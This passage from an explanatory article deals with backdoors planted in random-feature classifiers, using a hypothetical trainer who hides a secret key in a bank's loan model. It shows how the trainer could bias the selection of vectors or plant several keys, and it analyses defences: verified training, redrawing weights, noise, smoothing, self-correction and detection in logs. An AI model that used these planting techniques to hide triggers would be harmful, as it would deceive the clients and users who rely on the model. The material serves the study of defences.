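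The bank also has to stop Snoogle from choosing among the vectors afterwards. Suppose the seed produces 12,000 vectors and Snoogle delivers 1,200, claiming to have picked them at random. It could instead keep the 10% whose inner products with a secret key lie within 0.05 of a half-integer, then use the key to flip about 94% of decisions. Comparing the kept and discarded vectors wouldn't help the bank, because if Snoogle adds a little noise to the inner products before selecting, distinguishing its selection from a random one is as hard as solving CLWE. Snoogle could also discard a feature by setting its output weight to zero, so the bank should rerun the fitting of the output layer too.

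The 2022 paper does not explain how a trainer could prove that they sampled correctly. The finished weights can't settle the question, since planted ones pass every efficient test. The proof therefore has to tie the weights to random numbers that the trainer could not control, such as the result of a joint coin toss. Manuel Blum introduced coin-tossing protocols in 1981, and a version for several servers works like this:

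1. Each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment to it, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope.
2. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their strings.
3. Everyone combines the strings bit by bit, writing 1 wherever an odd number of them have a 1.

If at least one server picked its string at random, the result is random. Without the commitments, the last server could choose its string after seeing the others and so determine the result. A server can still refuse to reveal its string and force a new round, but if the result serves only as a seed, this gives the server no more power than the seed search described above.

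Goldwasser and colleagues name two drawbacks of verified training. First, proving that the computation was done correctly takes considerably more work than doing it. Second, the approach suits clients who buy only computing power. A client who also buys expertise lets the trainer decide how to build the model, and a decision such as which features to keep can be enough to plant a backdoor key.

The bank can do without a proof because it sees every weight and can repeat the computation. Proofs matter more when the trainer keeps the data or the model secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs of training, which show that a trainer followed a public algorithm and can do so without revealing the training data. According to the paper, these proofs are feasible for useful but limited models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI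 x Crypto* (2026) describes training as substantially harder to prove than a model's predictions, because it runs for a long time and often involves randomness.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a way to prove that a language model's further training followed agreed rules. The proof fails if the trainer uses unapproved data, skips or reorders updates, changes the training settings or exceeds agreed quotas. This list does not include a dishonest random draw of the original weights. A proof of training could cover that draw if the public algorithm began by generating the weights from an agreed seed.

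### Redrawing the first layer

If the bank has the training data, it can discard Snoogle's first layer, draw its own and refit the output weights. The old key's inner products with the new vectors are then ordinary Gaussian numbers, so the backdoor is gone. This takes little computing time for random-feature networks. Rahimi and Recht, for example, needed nine seconds for 32,000 records. But the bank has then done Snoogle's job itself, and it keeps only choices such as the number of features and the scaling of the data.

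A client who bought a finished network but has no labelled data can collect unlabelled inputs, label them with that network and train a new network on the results. The new network may repeat the original's mistakes, but it won't inherit the backdoor key as long as the client draws its first layer and collects the inputs independently of the original trainer.

Adding noise to the first layer requires even less. Like the random changes from retraining, independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 per weight is enough to disable a key of length 20. Ordinary inputs are much shorter than the key, so the noise affects them less. If an input lies within 0.5 of the average input, and the client adjusts the phases so that the average input keeps its old feature values, each feature shifts by at most about 0.0125 cycles. About 2.5% of decisions on ordinary inputs change, mostly marginal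 ones.

A key with ten nonzero coordinates has a length of only 6.3, so disabling it takes more noise than disabling a longer key, about 0.08 per weight. That much noise could change up to 8% of ordinary decisions. Snoogle can't get around the noise by making the key much shorter, because a very short key would be detectable.

Redrawing the random weights or adding noise makes the old key only as effective as any other vector of its length. The network is still not robust, because any such vector flips about half of the decisions.

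### Why averaging over nearby inputs fails

Randomised smoothing replaces the network's answer at x with its average answer at many points around x. Goldwasser and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and average the outputs, which must lie between −1 and 1. Their Theorem 7.1 guarantees that the smoothed function changes by at most

(e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖

between any two inputs x and y. This holds for every network, however maliciously someone built it.

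But smoothing can reduce accuracy. If the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance and the inputs are spread evenly over some region, the theorem limits the added average error to 2Lσ√D. The client can measure the smoothed network's accuracy directly instead of trusting these assumptions. According to the paper, a constant number of queries per prediction is enough, but by its formula that number is about 106,000 for an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence.

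For a key of length 6.3, the guarantee is informative only if σ is above 12. At smaller values, it allows the key to change the output by 2 or more, and two outputs between −1 and 1 can never differ by more than 2 anyway. In the paper's example, the true function is so smooth that L is at most D^(−3/4), where D is the number of inputs, and the client sets σ to εD^(1/4), where ε is the network's original error. If ε is 0.1, the network needs about 900 billion inputs before the theorem guarantees that the key's effect is below 0.25.

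A cosine network loses its signal long before that, because averaging multiplies each feature by exp(−2π²σ²‖g‖²), where g is the feature's weight vector and ‖g‖² is about D. The table shows the result for 64 inputs.

| Noise per coordinate, σ | Typical length of the noise | Share of a typical feature that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 88% |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0003% |
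| 0.79 | 6.3, the key's length | 10⁻³⁴² |
| 12 | 96 | 10⁻⁷⁹⁰⁰⁰ |

These figures are for averaging the features. Averaging the final decisions, as in the theorem, fails at a similar scale because noise much longer than the kernel's width makes each decision random.

Even a small σ doesn't help, because the key flips the network's decision almost everywhere, including at the noisy points around x. So for any σ, the average around x + bk is the negative of the average around x. The smoothed network can satisfy the theorem only because its outputs shrink towards zero as σ grows.

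Smoothing can work against other backdoors, such as those that change the answer only at isolated points. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the smoothing parameter σ can prepare a backdoor that uses larger changes to the input. They also describe a version of their signature-based backdoor that uses error-correcting codes to withstand a limited amount of noise.

### Removing a backdoor by asking elsewhere

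Smoothing relies on the network's outputs near the suspicious input, where a dishonest trainer may have tampered with them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) instead queries the model at random inputs and uses those outputs to work out the answer for the suspicious input.

The idea comes from the self-correction of computer programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, you pick a random u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. Each input on its own looks random, so whoever chose x and y can't steer you towards inputs the program gets wrong. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

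Applying this to a model requires the true labels to have enough structure that the answers at other inputs determine the answer at x. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume nothing about the model except its accuracy, which the client can test. They guarantee that the repaired predictions will be essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. Their methods cover three kinds of labels, all for inputs spread evenly over a known domain.

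One method protects users whose inputs consist of +1s and −1s. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of input coordinates, and the method requires every nonzero weight in the true function to have absolute value at least some threshold τ. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm queries the model to find the products with large weights. The user then estimates the weights from fresh labelled examples and discards the model. Any sufficiently accurate model yields the same list of products, so a backdoor can't influence the result.

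This covers shallow decision trees and functions of a few variables, but the model must be very accurate. For yes-or-no labels, the theorem allows an error of at most (τ/12)². A decision tree of depth four has τ = 1/8, so the model may be wrong on only one input in 9,200. Even if the labels depend on a single variable, the limit is 0.7%, whereas Rahimi and Recht's network had an error of 14.9% on the Adult records. A bank that accepted only +1s and −1s would already have blocked the cosine key, because the key's entries are arbitrary real numbers.

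If the labels are close to a linear function, the client can recover the value at a single input x:

1. Draw a random point from the domain.
2. Draw another point on the line from x through the first one, in such a way that this point, taken alone, is also evenly distributed over the domain.
3. Ask the model for its values at both points and extend the straight line through them back to x.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median.

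This needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the input dimension D. But in high dimensions, random points are usually far from x and all at about the same distance from it, so extending the line magnifies errors. The theorem requires the model to be accurate within δ/(20D) on most inputs to predict a score within δ. When D is 64, predicting a score within 0.1 requires a model accurate to about 0.00008.

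A refined version magnifies errors less if the noise in the true labels is benign. For polynomials of degree d, the client queries d + 1 points on a line, and errors can grow by a factor on the order of (Dd²)^d.

The conditions concern the true labels and the inputs, so random-feature networks are not covered as a class. A backdoored cosine network still qualifies if the bank's data meet the conditions, but they probably don't, because the bank chose random features to get curved boundaries. If a linear rule were enough, it could have trained a linear model with little computation. Loan applications are also not spread evenly over a simple region.

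Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no such method can work for all data. If the labels have no structure, a query about one input gives no information about another, so repairing a model takes about as many examples as training a new one. Training a new random-feature network takes little compute, so redrawing the first layer is the better choice whenever the client has data.

### Using the key may expose it

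The cosine key changes the input so much that a simple range check may catch it. The kernel's width limits how far apart the data can usefully be. Suppose 64 inputs vary independently by equal amounts and two applications are typically 0.3 apart. Each input then has a standard deviation of about 0.027, while the key changes ten of them by about 2 each, or 75 standard deviations. If requested loan amounts had a standard deviation of $10,000, the key would change the amount by $750,000, which is hard to reconcile with altering only its last few digits.

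The check takes almost no computation, but how well it works depends on the data. If the applications form tight clusters that are far apart, or vary in only a few directions, ordinary applications may range over several units, and the altered ones may not stand out.

The bank can also search its logs for the key. If a refused customer applies again after Snoogle's "profile-cleaning", subtracting the old application from the new one gives the key exactly, provided nothing else changed. Finding the same difference for two customers would be strong evidence of a backdoor, since honest corrections rarely match in ten real-valued fields.

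The altered applications can reveal the key even without the originals. In the example with 64 inputs, if 1% of the logged applications contain the key, the variance along its direction is about 560 times the ordinary variance. Spectral tests would find the key immediately in these applications, although they fail on the first-layer weights. If only one application in 10,000 contains the key, the variance is still almost seven times ordinary.

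Snoogle could subtract the key for some customers, or add small random changes that don't affect the decision, but the differences between the altered and original applications would still lie close to a single line. Choudhary and colleagues' trigger is also a fixed pattern added to every image, so comparing an original with its altered version reveals that pattern too, except at pixels that reach the limits of the brightness range.

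Snoogle's business is also at risk, because a customer who paid for the service once could work out the key and resell the service. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call the backdoor highly replicable. Their signature-based backdoor avoids this problem.

Once the bank knows the key, it can remove each application's component along the key's direction. This makes applications x and x + bk identical, so the key has no effect, and the bank loses only one of the D directions in its data.

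However, Snoogle may have planted more than one key. The 2022 paper describes a single key, but a trainer could divide the input coordinates into groups and plant an independent key in each. The combination is also undetectable under the lattice assumption, which can be proved by replacing the groups with ordinary Gaussian numbers one at a time. With 10,000 input coordinates and 100 per key, there is room for 100 keys, and seeing one reveals nothing about the others. A bank that discovers a key should therefore redraw the whole first layer.
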